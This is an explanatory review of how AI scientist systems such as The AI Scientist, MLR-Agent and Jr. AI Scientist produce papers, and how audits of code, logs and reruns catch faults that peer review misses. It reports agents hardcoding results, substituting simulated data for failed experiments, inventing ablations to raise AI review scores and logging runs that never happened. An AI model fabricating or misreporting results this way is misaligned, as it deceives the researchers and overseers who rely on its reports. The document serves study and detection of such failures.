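# Reproducing results versus reviewing write-ups of AI-generated scientific research

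## What a reviewer reads and what an auditor can check

An AI scientist system is software that takes a research project from idea to finished paper with little or no human help. It runs on large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which generate text and code. Most of these systems do machine learning research, since experiments in that field usually run entirely on a computer. Their output looks like ordinary conference papers, and human reviewers have scored at least one of these papers highly enough for acceptance at a workshop.

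Someone deciding whether to believe an AI-generated paper can read it, as a peer reviewer does, or audit the code and records behind it. Auditing is more practical here than with most human research because the software can save every script it ran and every number it produced.

### How the systems work and what they leave behind

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the usual workflow into four stages: forming a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators, follows this pattern. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps in detail.

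A person names a subfield. A language model then proposes research directions, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and searches a literature database to discard ideas too close to published work. It writes a Python script for an experiment, and the surrounding software runs it. If the script crashes, the software stores the error message, and a model may later try to fix the script. If the script works, the model draws plots and proposes variations. In the more open-ended version of the system, these attempts form a branching tree that grows through four phases: a first prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations (reruns that remove or change one component to see what it contributed). At the end of each phase, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next.

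After each experiment, the system also writes notes in what Lu and colleagues call an experimental journal. In the simpler version of The AI Scientist, which starts from human-supplied code, the model writes the results section by analysing this journal. A language model can therefore copy a number twice, first from the program output into the notes and then from the notes into the paper.

The paper is a small part of the material left at the end of a project. Lu and colleagues' software stores the script, the plan, any error trace, the runtime, the performance figures and the plots for every attempt. A project's artifacts are its code, data, configuration files, logs and result files. The trace log records, step by step, what the system planned, ran and obtained, including the runs that the paper leaves out.

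Outsiders can usually read an AI research system's code, but they can see what happened when it ran much less often. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% had released code. Only 38% had released execution traces or random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run so that someone else can repeat it exactly.

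### What peer review judges and what it takes on trust

Peer reviewers judge from the manuscript whether a question is worth asking, whether the method suits it, whether the experiments support the conclusions and whether the writing is clear. Luo and colleagues note that journals and conferences sometimes look at the code as well, but they mainly review the paper.

AI reviewers, language models that read a manuscript and return comments and scores, have the same limit. The one built into The AI Scientist reads the PDF and scores it for soundness, presentation and contribution. It produces five reviews and merges them into one, which averages out differences between the reviews but adds no evidence about the experiments, because all five are based on the same PDF. Lu and colleagues validated this reviewer by comparing its verdicts with past conference decisions, so they tested how well it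 agreed with people who had mostly read manuscripts too.

A reviewer therefore has to trust that the experiments took place, that the code does what the methods section describes, and that the authors have not left out runs that would change the conclusions. In AI-written papers, these assumptions can be wrong with no sign of it in the text. When Luo and colleagues tested two systems, both sometimes ran experiments on a fraction of the supplied data, or on data they had generated themselves, and some of the resulting papers did not mention it.

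### Four checks

Suppose an AI scientist system writes a paper about a new way to train a program that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. According to the abstract, the new method reaches 91.3% accuracy on a test set of photographs held back from training, compared with 87% for the baseline, an existing method.

In *paper-only review*, the reviewer judges the study from its manuscript alone. The reviewer can ask whether 91.3% is plausible for this kind of task, whether the abstract agrees with the tables, and whether the test set is large enough to justify reporting a decimal place.

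*Static analysis* means reading the code without running it. The auditor works backwards from the 91.3% to find which script produces it, which function computes accuracy, and which photographs go into the calculation. *Beyond the Text* (2026) automates this for agent-written papers. Its software matches each claim to the code that should implement it, reading the configuration files and entry scripts first and then the relevant functions. If reading the code is not enough to check a claim, the software specifies what to run and what output to expect.

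*Comparison with trace logs and result files* means searching the recorded outputs for the specific run that produced a reported number. Establishing this link, called provenance, is difficult because a search for 0.913 in a folder of thousands of numbers may well find a match by accident. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, therefore also test whether the labels around the value in a result file identify the quantity that the audited paper describes.

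*Re-execution* means running the supplied code again and comparing the output with the paper. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) points out that a check may cover only some entries in a table, or may recalculate them from supplied data without repeating the experiment. For the leaf paper, recomputing accuracy from a saved file of predictions would take seconds and test little beyond the final division, while retraining the model might take days. A report that the result reran therefore means little unless the auditor states what was rerun.

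Published audits do not always classify checks in the same way. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, a system that audits AI-written papers claim by claim, count comparison with stored logs as part of static analysis and run code only for the claims still unresolved after that. Of 206 claims in which the reported value did not match the actual results, 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or other artifacts and 10.2% with a fresh run. The share for re-execution is low partly because it came second, but the figures do show how much an auditor can find without running any code.

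### Re-execution is not replication

All four checks examine the original experiment, whereas replication is a new experiment that tests the same claim. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as getting consistent results across separate studies of the same question.

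The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results hold up, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), "reproduced" now means that an independent group got the result with the authors' own artifacts, and "replicated" means that it did so with artifacts it developed itself. Older badges keep the old meanings. "Replication" has another sense in the AI Scientist, where "replication nodes" are repeat runs of the system's own experiment with different random seeds.

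For the leaf paper, re-execution would mean running the supplied script on the supplied photographs. In a replication, another team would write its own code, perhaps photograph its own leaves, and test whether the training method still helps. The script can reproduce the reported results even if the method is worthless, and the other team can find no benefit even if the first paper described its own experiment accurately.

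### One number, five faults

There are at least five ways in which the 91.3% could mislead.

A script may contain a line that sets accuracy to 0.913 and no code that counts correct answers. Chen and colleagues found a real case in a paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5. The evaluation script started from a fixed value of 0.85 and added random noise, which also produced a realistic-looking margin of error. Running such a script gives the expected number, but anyone who reads the code can see where the number comes from. The result file also matches, since the script wrote it, though an auditor may notice that there is no record of any training. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, guards against the same trick by its own agents. Parts of its grading rubric give a score of zero to a printed number with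 no execution trace.

The 91.3% may also be the best of 20 runs that averaged 88%. Training involves chance, so scores vary between runs. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.75 percentage points, the best of 20 will on average lie about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 91.3% (88 + 1.87 × 1.75), by luck alone. Choosing among versions is legitimate when researchers do it on separate validation data and use the test set once, at the end. Choosing by test score without disclosing it is post-hoc selection. An auditor can detect this from the trace log if it includes all 20 runs. There may be no sign of it in the code, because the agent could have launched the same script 20 times. Rerunning the script with the original seed gives 91.3% again, but with fresh seeds only about 3 runs in 100 would score that high.

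A third possibility is that the number belongs to a different experiment. Say the system also ran an easier version of the task, with two diseases instead of ten, and copied that run's 91.3% into the main table, while the ten-disease run had reached 86.4%. The code is sound and the number is in the files, so searching for 91.3% will find it. An auditor has to establish which run the file describes. Re-running the code works well here, provided the auditor runs the experiment named in the paper.

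Test data may also have leaked into training. Suppose the script cuts several crops from each photograph before dividing the crops into training and test sets. Crops of the same leaf then end up in both sets, and the test score counts correct answers on leaves the program has already seen. A careful reader of the code can spot that the two steps are in the wrong order, but the log shows a normal training run, and re-running the script gives 91.3% every time.

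Finally, the 91.3% may be correct but the comparison unfair. The system tried 40 combinations of settings for its own method and ran the baseline once, on default settings. With equal tuning, the baseline might have reached 91%. Of all these faults, a knowledgeable reviewer has the best chance of catching this one from the paper alone, by remembering what the baseline scores elsewhere. The configuration files and logs show that the system ran its own method 40 times and the baseline once, but the code has no errors, and someone still has to judge whether the difference in tuning matters.

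| What lies behind the 91.3% | Paper-only review | Static analysis | Comparison with logs and result files | Re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number typed into the script | No | Yes | Hints only | No |
| Best of 20 runs | No | Only if the script itself picks the best | Yes, if all runs are on record | Only with new seeds |
| Number from another run's file | No | Rarely | Yes, if the auditor identifies the run | Yes |
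| Test data in the training set | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Untuned baseline | Sometimes | Often | Yes | No |

The last column shows the limits of rerunning the code, which establishes only that code and paper agree. Rerunning reproduces both the typed-in number and the leaked result, because in both cases the code and paper do agree. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) makes the related point that generated code can run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) treats checking the code, checking that a result follows from the code, and checking the data as separate jobs, each with its own test. The leaked leaf result would pass the second test. Luo and colleagues found, however, that an AI auditor detects faults of this general kind more accurately with code and logs than with the paper alone.

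### Who wrote the log

The table treats the logs as accurate, but whether an auditor should do so depends on where they came from. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, can write its own account of what it did, such as the experimental journal in The AI Scientist. The harness, the software that passes the agent's commands to the computer and returns the output, can separately record which commands ran, when they ran, and what they output.

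A log written by the agent is the agent's own account of what it did, and that account can be false. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of language models' answers for statements that a computation had been run. Domain experts compared the suspicious answers with the code that the harness had executed, and confirmed that ten described runs that never happened as completed. The search relied on wording and would have missed other cases, so the ten answers show that this behaviour occurs but are weak evidence of how often.

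Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept machine-written result files as evidence and exclude the agent's notes, prose and code. This rule is sensible, but the agent usually wrote the script that produced the result file, so a score of 0.913 in that file may have been typed into the script rather than computed. Facts that the harness recorded directly are harder for the agent to fake. If the leaf paper describes six hours of training but the harness recorded that the script finished in four seconds, the result file is weak evidence.

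The same gap exists in *Into the Unknown*, where Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write follow-up papers to published and recent research. Each agent had to submit a paper, its code and its execution logs, and numbers in the paper had to trace to a log entry. An auditor can use this rule to check the paper against the logs, but the rule alone cannot show that the logs record what happened, because the agent submits them.

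Technical safeguards can narrow the gap. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) discusses digital signatures, hash chains, and logs that accept new entries but no edits. In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change breaks the sequence. These safeguards make it harder to rewrite the record unnoticed and help an auditor separate entries made during the run from ones reconstructed afterwards. They don't fix a bad experiment, so a tamper-proof log of the leaf project would still include the leaked 91.3%.

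### What "fabrication" means in these studies

Most studies of AI-written papers use "fabrication" for a mismatch, without any finding about intent, although in everyday use and in research misconduct cases the word suggests that someone knowingly made something up. Chen and colleagues apply it when the methods in the paper differ from what the code implements, or when the reported results differ from those the code produces. Among the 1,174 claims they labelled as experiment fabrication, 24.0% involved a formula or metric that the code computed incorrectly and 3.5% resulted from a bug, which most people would call errors in a human's paper.

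The definition is also narrower than it sounds. The typed-in 91.3% and the number from the wrong file would both count as fabrication. The untuned baseline probably would not, as long as the paper described the runs accurately, because the code does produce both numbers. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer the more neutral term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it.

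When Alfaqeeh and colleagues cannot find a value in the available files, they label it "not found" rather than fabricated, since the system may have computed the value and never saved it. If the leaf project's software had cleared its output folder to free disk space, nobody could trace the 91.3%, but it might still be right.

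## The AI Scientist: an accepted workshop paper and an independent evaluation

In early 2025, The AI Scientist wrote what its developers believe is the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same peer review that human researchers face. The developers then examined the code behind that paper and found problems that the published reviews do not mention. At about the same time, an outside group tested an older version of the system and found wrong or invented numbers in more than half of its manuscripts.

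### Two versions and a built-in reviewer

AI Scientist-v1 (2024), the simpler version, starts from a template, which is code supplied by humans. Lu and colleagues describe how a coding assistant called Aider edits the template, runs up to five experiments in sequence and tries up to four times to fix each one that crashes.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template and introduced the branching search and the repeat runs with new random seeds. It also uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to criticise the plots and compare each figure with its caption.

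Lu and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's decisions with past decisions at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of conference-accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of conference-rejected papers that it rejected. The AI reviewer reached 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training. The figure for human reviewers was also 66%.

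However, the AI reviewer and the humans made very different mistakes. The AI reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected (52% for 2025), against 17% for humans. It rejected only 17% of accepted papers, against 52% for humans. The comparison is rough, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the human figures come from a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, where two committees independently judged the same submissions. Still, false acceptances matter most if the reviewer is meant to keep weak papers out, and its false acceptance rate was much higher than that of humans.

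The developers mainly use the scores to measure progress. The 2026 *Nature* paper also reports that papers written with newer language models scored higher, with the fitted trend accounting for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments per paper. Lu and colleagues conclude that paper quality will keep improving as models improve and computing gets cheaper. They may well be right, but a reviewer that sees only the PDF cannot distinguish better experiments from better write-ups.

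### The workshop test

The developers wanted to know whether human reviewers would accept a paper from AI Scientist-v2. With the organisers' consent, they chose an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites negative results and unexpected failures.

Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme and picked three of the about 40 ideas it generated. They ran the full system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript from each set. According to Lu and colleagues, one criterion for choosing a manuscript was whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, so the papers had passed a human code check before any reviewer saw them. Nobody edited the text, code or figures, but for a paper on crop pests the developers downloaded the dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size.

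The three papers went in among 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated and could opt out of reviewing them, but they did not know which ones were. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the scores, out of 10:

| Paper | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (a training penalty for neural networks) | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
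| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Label noise (wrong labels in training data) | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

Only the regularization paper scored above the acceptance threshold. It ranked in about the top 45% of submissions to a workshop that accepted 70%, whereas the main conference accepted 32%. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, which the workshop's form defined as quite likely not having understood central parts of the paper.

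The workshop paper was accepted only in a qualified sense, because it was withdrawn before the organisers carried out the final meta-review. The developers had agreed with them beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, since the research community had not yet decided whether to publish AI-generated work alongside human work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at the meta-review, though Lu and colleagues report that the organisers considered acceptance very likely.

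Two other systems, Zochi and Carl, also got papers through peer review, but people checked their work along the way. Zochi's paper passed review at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology.

### What the developers found in their own papers

Yamada and colleagues published their comments on all three papers, along with a review of the code. The regularization paper tests whether a penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network learns to work out short sums such as 3+4, and the paper reports that the penalty does not help. According to the manuscript, none of the 200 test expressions were in the training data.

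The code did nothing to ensure this. It randomly picked two digits from 1 to 9 and one of two operators, which allows only 162 different expressions (9 × 9 × 2). Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times, with 1,000 training expressions each time, and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

The real overlap was probably much larger than 57%. After 1,000 random draws from 162 expressions, the chance that a given expression has never come up is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so almost every test item should have appeared in training. Counting each repeated test expression once, which leaves about 115, and still dividing by 200 gives 57%. If that is what happened, the test mostly measured performance on sums the network had already seen in training, and the paper provides very little evidence about new combinations. A reader could have guessed this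 by counting the possible sums described in the manuscript, but would have needed the code to confirm it.

The method also differed from its description. The paper's equation penalises changes in the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence so far. The code instead penalises differences between embeddings, the vectors that represent each input symbol before the network processes the sequence. One reviewer summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state and called it an interesting idea, but had no way to know that the system had tested something else.

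Another error was visible in the PDF. An appendix reports that adding attention, a mechanism that lets the network focus on relevant parts of its input, gave accuracy similar to the baseline. The figure beside that text shows accuracy with attention reaching 100%, well above the baseline. The caption repeats the mistaken conclusion, even though the system has a step for comparing figures with captions. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the contradiction, and one suggests trying a different architecture because attention might help.

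Yamada and colleagues re-ran this experiment and again got 100% accuracy, against 85% for the baseline. When they replaced the numbers 1 to 9 with 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and 0% without it. The rerun confirmed the reported figure, but only the changed experiment showed how much that figure depended on an easy task.

In the label-noise paper, the system reported an experiment it had never run. The manuscript says that temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting a model's overconfidence, brought only limited improvement, but the code defines temperature scaling and never uses it. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the model writing the paper inferred from the plan and the code that the experiment had taken place. One workshop reviewer came close to catching this, complaining that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear. The text also misreported values from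 the plots, giving an accuracy of 85% where the plot showed 75%, and a calibration error of 0.35 where it showed 0.23 or 0.24.

The pest paper describes "multi-dataset training", but the code trained a separate model on each dataset. An earlier script was meant to train one model on all the datasets together, but it failed to run, and the system used a simpler one that worked. One reviewer asked what the term could mean when the datasets had different numbers of classes. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 praised multi-dataset training as a strategy for improving performance. The manuscript also gives the size of the full dataset, 25,126 images, although the experiments used about 2,500.

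The code review also confirmed that the function for measuring calibration error agreed with a standard software library and that the pest paper's robustness score worked as described. The developers were fairly generous to the regularization paper, considering the overlap. They called it technically sound and gave it 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper, a borderline accept, and 4 as a conference paper. They thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

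### An outside test of the first version

For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) installed AI Scientist-v1 and ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, a field they knew well. A computer science undergraduate wrote the template, which trained a simple algorithm on a public set of 100,000 film ratings. The group supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more.

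Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. The scripts crashed, so no audit was needed to find these failures. The other seven each led to a manuscript, at an average cost of about $6 in model fees.

Four of the seven manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, including wrong settings and performance figures. Beel and colleagues do not say how they checked the numbers or how many were wrong in each manuscript. The errors in settings suggest that they compared the text with the code or output files, which they had because they ran the system themselves. The sample is small, so four out of seven is statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%.

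One idea supplied to the system was e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits the data into *k* parts and tests on each in turn. The e-fold method saves energy by choosing a smaller number of parts as it goes. The experiment was meant to compare settings from 2 to 5, but the value stayed at 2 throughout, and the system never re-ran the ordinary method for comparison. The manuscript still made e-fold look better than k-fold, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because e-fold can only save energy. The stuck setting was a fault in the code, but recognising the result as impossible took knowledge of the method, which this group had helped to develop. The system had also labelled the idea as novel, although the group's papers on it were in the database it searched.

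Careful reading was enough to find some of the faults. One manuscript claimed to have made an algorithm more energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use went up. Another still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here" instead of conclusions.

The built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, which seems right, but it overlooked their flawed results and missing sections. It often objected to the use of a single small dataset, a limit that came from the group's own template. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten human-written papers, five of which had been accepted at conferences and five rejected. It rejected nine and accepted one that human reviewers had rejected. In the *Nature* tests, where the reviewer ran on a newer model, it was far too lenient. Ten papers is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that what a score means depends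 a good deal on which model the reviewer uses.

The invented numbers that Beel and colleagues found in their independent audit were in manuscripts from AI Scientist-v1, whereas the paper that passed peer review came from AI Scientist-v2. The audited manuscripts were also written with a different set of models and on a different subject. For the accepted paper, the closest thing to an audit is the developers' own code review, which found overlapping data and a misdescribed method but no invented results.

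### What the developers say and what they changed

The developers accept that the system makes serious mistakes. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations, weak methodological rigour and hallucinations among its common failures, and say these could prevent people from reliably trusting its output. They mainly argue that once a machine learning method starts to work, more computing power and better models often improve it very quickly. In the abstract of a talk at the same workshop, also titled *The AI Scientist-v2*, the developers acknowledged that verifying the system's output takes a lot of time. Sakana AI watermarks its generated papers and wants the research community to agree on rules for disclosing AI authorship.

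Some of the changes since 2024 address faults like those Beel and colleagues found. Repeated runs give a measure of uncertainty, which the v1 manuscripts lacked, and the image checks should catch some missing or mislabelled figures. For the *Nature* paper, the developers also switched to newer models and had one of them criticise each script after it ran. But the paper's methods section does not describe any step for tracing the numbers in the finished text back to their source. Without one, a later version could still misquote a plot or report an experiment that was planned but never run.

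### When the review score becomes the target

In its 2025 announcement, Sakana AI wrote that it did not want passing peer review to become the technology's sole purpose. The worry is reasonable, because developers who choose between versions of a system by review score will keep whatever raises the score. Better experiments might raise it, but so might smoother prose, more confident claims or leaving out an awkward result. Choosing experiments by their test scores creates a related bias within a single project.

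*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the write-up alone can sway AI reviewers. In one experiment, rewording papers without changing their content changed the scores that AI reviewers gave. In another, called BadScientist, AI agents wrote up experiments that nobody had run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the resulting papers.

Liu and colleagues then use game theory to model what happens when a whole research community responds to such incentives. Authors in the model choose between acceptance-oriented work, designed to score well, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of quality that take little effort to check. Over time, members of each group copy whichever practice brings greater rewards. Both humans and AI systems can follow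 any of these strategies.

In the main example, acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work 0.2, in units where an acceptance is worth 1. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. If *y* is the share of reviews done by proxy, an author who switches to acceptance-oriented work gains

0.1 − 0.2 + 0.4*y* = 0.4*y* − 0.1.

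The 0.1 is the saving in cost, and the rest is the change in the chance of acceptance. Authors gain from switching once *y* exceeds 0.25, so they can start to switch while three quarters of reviews are still careful. For reviewers, the gain from switching to proxy assessment is 0.4*x* − 0.2, where *x* is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work. This gain rises with *x* because such work is assumed to add to the reviewing load, which makes shortcuts more tempting, and it turns positive when *x* passes one half.

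These two thresholds produce two stable outcomes. If both shares start below their thresholds, the community moves towards exploratory work and careful review. If both start above, it moves towards acceptance-oriented work and proxy review. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on the exact starting point and on how fast each group adapts. Once proxy review has taken over, an author who switches back alone loses acceptances and a reviewer who does so just does more work, so neither has a reason to switch first.

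The venue accepts 65% of submissions under both proxy review and careful review, so its publication count is the same. Liu and colleagues assume that an acceptance-oriented paper, once accepted, has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one. This assumption directly lowers the value per submission from 0.65 under careful review to 0.39 under proxy review. When they set the relative value to 1.2 instead, authors and reviewers behave as before, but the value under proxy review rises to 0.78, which is higher than under careful review.

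The variation most relevant to a system that writes papers for $6 lets acceptance-oriented authors submit twice as often. Even if every reviewer is careful, these authors earn 2 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.70 per period, while exploratory authors earn 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. Cheap production can therefore draw authors away from exploratory work even if reviewing gets no worse.

In the model, escape is also possible if an institution assigns and pays for careful assessments of more than 75% of submissions, which brings authors back. A reward of more than 0.2 for each careful review also works, by bringing reviewers back, after which authors follow. Temporary support can be enough if it lasts until the new habits sustain themselves.

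These results assume that proxy review favours acceptance-oriented work and that such work makes careful review less attractive. When Liu and colleagues removed the effect on reviewers or reversed the effect on authors, the starting points they tested ended in careful review. They used illustrative numbers, without estimating either effect from a real conference, and present the result as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast. The 75% threshold also assumes that the institution finds extra people to do the checking. If they came from the same pool of volunteer reviewers, the added workload could increase the pressure to take shortcuts.

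## How invented results enter a paper: MLR-Bench and Jr. AI Scientist

AI Scientist-v2 reported a temperature-scaling experiment that it had never run, and its developers could only suspect how the claim had got into the paper. In 2025, two other groups published more direct evidence of how invented results enter papers, because they had watched their agents work and kept the logs and drafts. In one project, a coding agent made up data when it could not get experiments to run. In the other, the main experiments were real, but the writing agent invented extra ones when a reviewer asked for them.

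### Ten experiments in MLR-Bench

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI agents do open-ended machine learning research, using 201 tasks drawn from workshops at three leading conferences. Each task is little more than the workshop's overview and list of topics, so the agent has to find its own research question. Their system, MLR-Agent, generates an idea, searches the literature, writes a proposal, runs experiments and writes the paper. The researchers tried models from several companies for the ideas and the writing, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

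To keep the experiments manageable, the group hand-picked ten of the 201 tasks for this stage. All ten came from ICLR 2025 workshops, and most were about the trustworthiness of AI.

An AI reviewer called MLR-Judge scores the papers from 1 to 10 for clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality. It averages the scores given by two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Unlike the reviewer built into The AI Scientist, MLR-Judge can also read the code and, when assessing the experiments, the execution log. Its scoring guide explicitly includes the question of whether the results are real or fake.

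Ten experienced conference reviewers scored papers using the same guide, with two reviewers per paper. On all five criteria, the gaps between the judge's scores and a human's did not differ significantly from the gaps between two humans. That is a modest standard, since human reviewers often disagree and a small study can easily miss a real difference. The judge also averages scores from two models, Gemini and Claude, which hides a large disagreement between them. When the group ran AI Scientist-v2 on the same ten tasks, Gemini gave AI Scientist-v2's papers 5.0 for soundness and MLR-Agent's papers 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6. The averages were 3.7 and 3.8, so the two systems looked almost identical.

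MLR-Judge found that the results rested on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of the ten projects, which is the source of the widely quoted 80% figure. With only ten cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if the tasks had been a random sample. The count also depends on the AI judge being right.

In a separate analysis with more human checking, two AI models listed suspected faults in ten papers from each system, and people then examined the evidence. They confirmed faked results in more than half of MLR-Agent's papers and in almost all of AI Scientist-v2's. About as many papers described methods that their code did not implement. People checked only what the models had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but would not have found faults that both models missed.

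### From a failed run to a table of results

In one MLR-Bench project, a human reviewer doubted the results because the R² values, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model explains, were unrealistic. The AI judge rejected the same results after inspecting the code. When Chen, Xiong and colleagues read the execution log, they found the coding agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead.

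Programmers often use stand-in numbers to check that a script works before the real data arrive. Here the stand-ins became the findings, and the pipeline formatted them like any other results. The coding agent is instructed to produce a structured results file, plots with data points, and a summary with tables comparing the new method with the baselines. Another model, instructed to include tables and figures, writes the paper from this material. Unless the coding agent labels the numbers as simulated, the writing model has little to distinguish them from measurements.

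The coding agent did this even though its instructions prohibited synthetic results and fake data. The instructions also required it to debug the script until it ran without errors, make sure that no figure file was empty, and write up the results once all the experiments had succeeded, but they did not cover what to do if an experiment would not run. Simulated data met all these requirements except the ban on fake data, which is probably the hardest for software to check. Chen, Xiong and colleagues suspect that the agent has learned to favour output that looks complete. The logs are consistent with this but do not show why the agent acted as it did.

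Another instruction made auditing harder by requiring the agent to delete any dataset or saved model larger than one megabyte after each experiment. An auditor could still read the code and the log, but could no longer take a missing model file as a sign that the agent had not trained a model.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed in a different way. In slides about the benchmark, Chen, Xiong and colleagues add that it ran experiments reliably but could not design novel ones. It may have been reliable partly because conventional experiments are easier to get working.

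### How Jr. AI Scientist extends a paper

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system modelled on a new research student whose supervisor hands over a paper and asks for an improvement. The system receives the paper, its source text and its code. A language model lists the paper's limitations and proposes ideas, and Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, writes the new method into the existing code. The agent cannot run anything itself. Separate software runs each script and checks whether it has produced a result file, so crashes at least are recorded. Once a version works, the system makes up to 50 further attempts, stopping when one beats the original method. It then runs ablations.

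The group tried this on three published papers, with their authors' permission. Two were about recognising images that fall outside the categories a model was trained on, and the third was about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data.

Real runs could still produce false improvements. On one of the image tasks, the coding agent often adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch of images. Test code in this field conventionally puts images from known and unknown categories in separate batches, so a batch's statistics partly reveal which kind it contains. The code did produce the reported accuracy, but the gain would vanish if each batch mixed the two kinds. Miyai and colleagues expect mistakes like this to persist even as coding agents improve, and say that only someone who knows the field can spot them.

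### Invented answers to a reviewer's request

The system wrote six manuscripts for each of the three papers. For each paper, a member of the group who knew the original well read the text, results and code of the six manuscripts and chose the best one. The group then checked the three chosen manuscripts against the code and result files. They found no citations of non-existent papers and no use of test data in training, but at least two of the three manuscripts described additional experiments that had never taken place. These were in the ablations and analysis, which readers are less likely to check closely than the main results.

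Miyai and colleagues had seen during development how such passages arise. Each draft goes through three rounds of revision, guided in part by comments from AI reviewers. When a reviewer commented that the ablation studies were insufficient, the writing agent often invented some and added them to the next draft, and the review score then went up. A person would have gone back and run more studies, but the writing agent works after the experiments are over. Liu and colleagues' model describes a community drifting towards whatever reviewers reward, and something similar happened here to a single manuscript in one round of revision.

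To stop the writing agent from inventing results, the group told it not to make up data when a reviewer asked for an experiment or analysis it could not supply. They also gave it structured summaries of every experiment's settings and outcomes. The summaries were particularly important because, without enough real information, the agent still tended to make things up even when told not to. Software also converted the ablation results directly into tables, which greatly reduced copying errors. Despite these measures, the chosen manuscripts contained invented experiments.

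Among the few manuscripts compared, review scores were a poor guide to which had the least invented content. DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, gave 6 to the manuscript that the group chose for one of the image papers. Others from the same batch scored 6.25 and 6.5, but when the group read them, it found more invented numbers and claims than in the one it chose.

Miyai and colleagues argue that current AI reviewers cannot detect invented results, because they see only the written paper. A more capable model would face the same limit.

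Some invented numbers are implausible in themselves, so the argument is slightly too strong. One human reviewer in the MLR-Bench study noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 on a measure where it should score close to 0.5. But an invented ablation in which each component adds a point of accuracy looks just like a real one. Miyai and colleagues propose a reviewing agent that can also read the code and result files. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers sometimes raised integrity concerns about papers with no experiments behind them but still gave them passing scores.

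### Tasks that cannot be finished honestly

The obstacles in MLR-Bench and Jr. AI Scientist arose during the work, but Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) deliberately built them into *SciIntegrity-Bench*. They wrote 33 research tasks, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct, and gave them to seven models from late 2025 and early 2026. Many of the tasks lack something essential. For example, a data file is empty, the agent has no key for an online service it must use, or a laboratory notebook has gaps in the procedure. The agent can quit and explain why.

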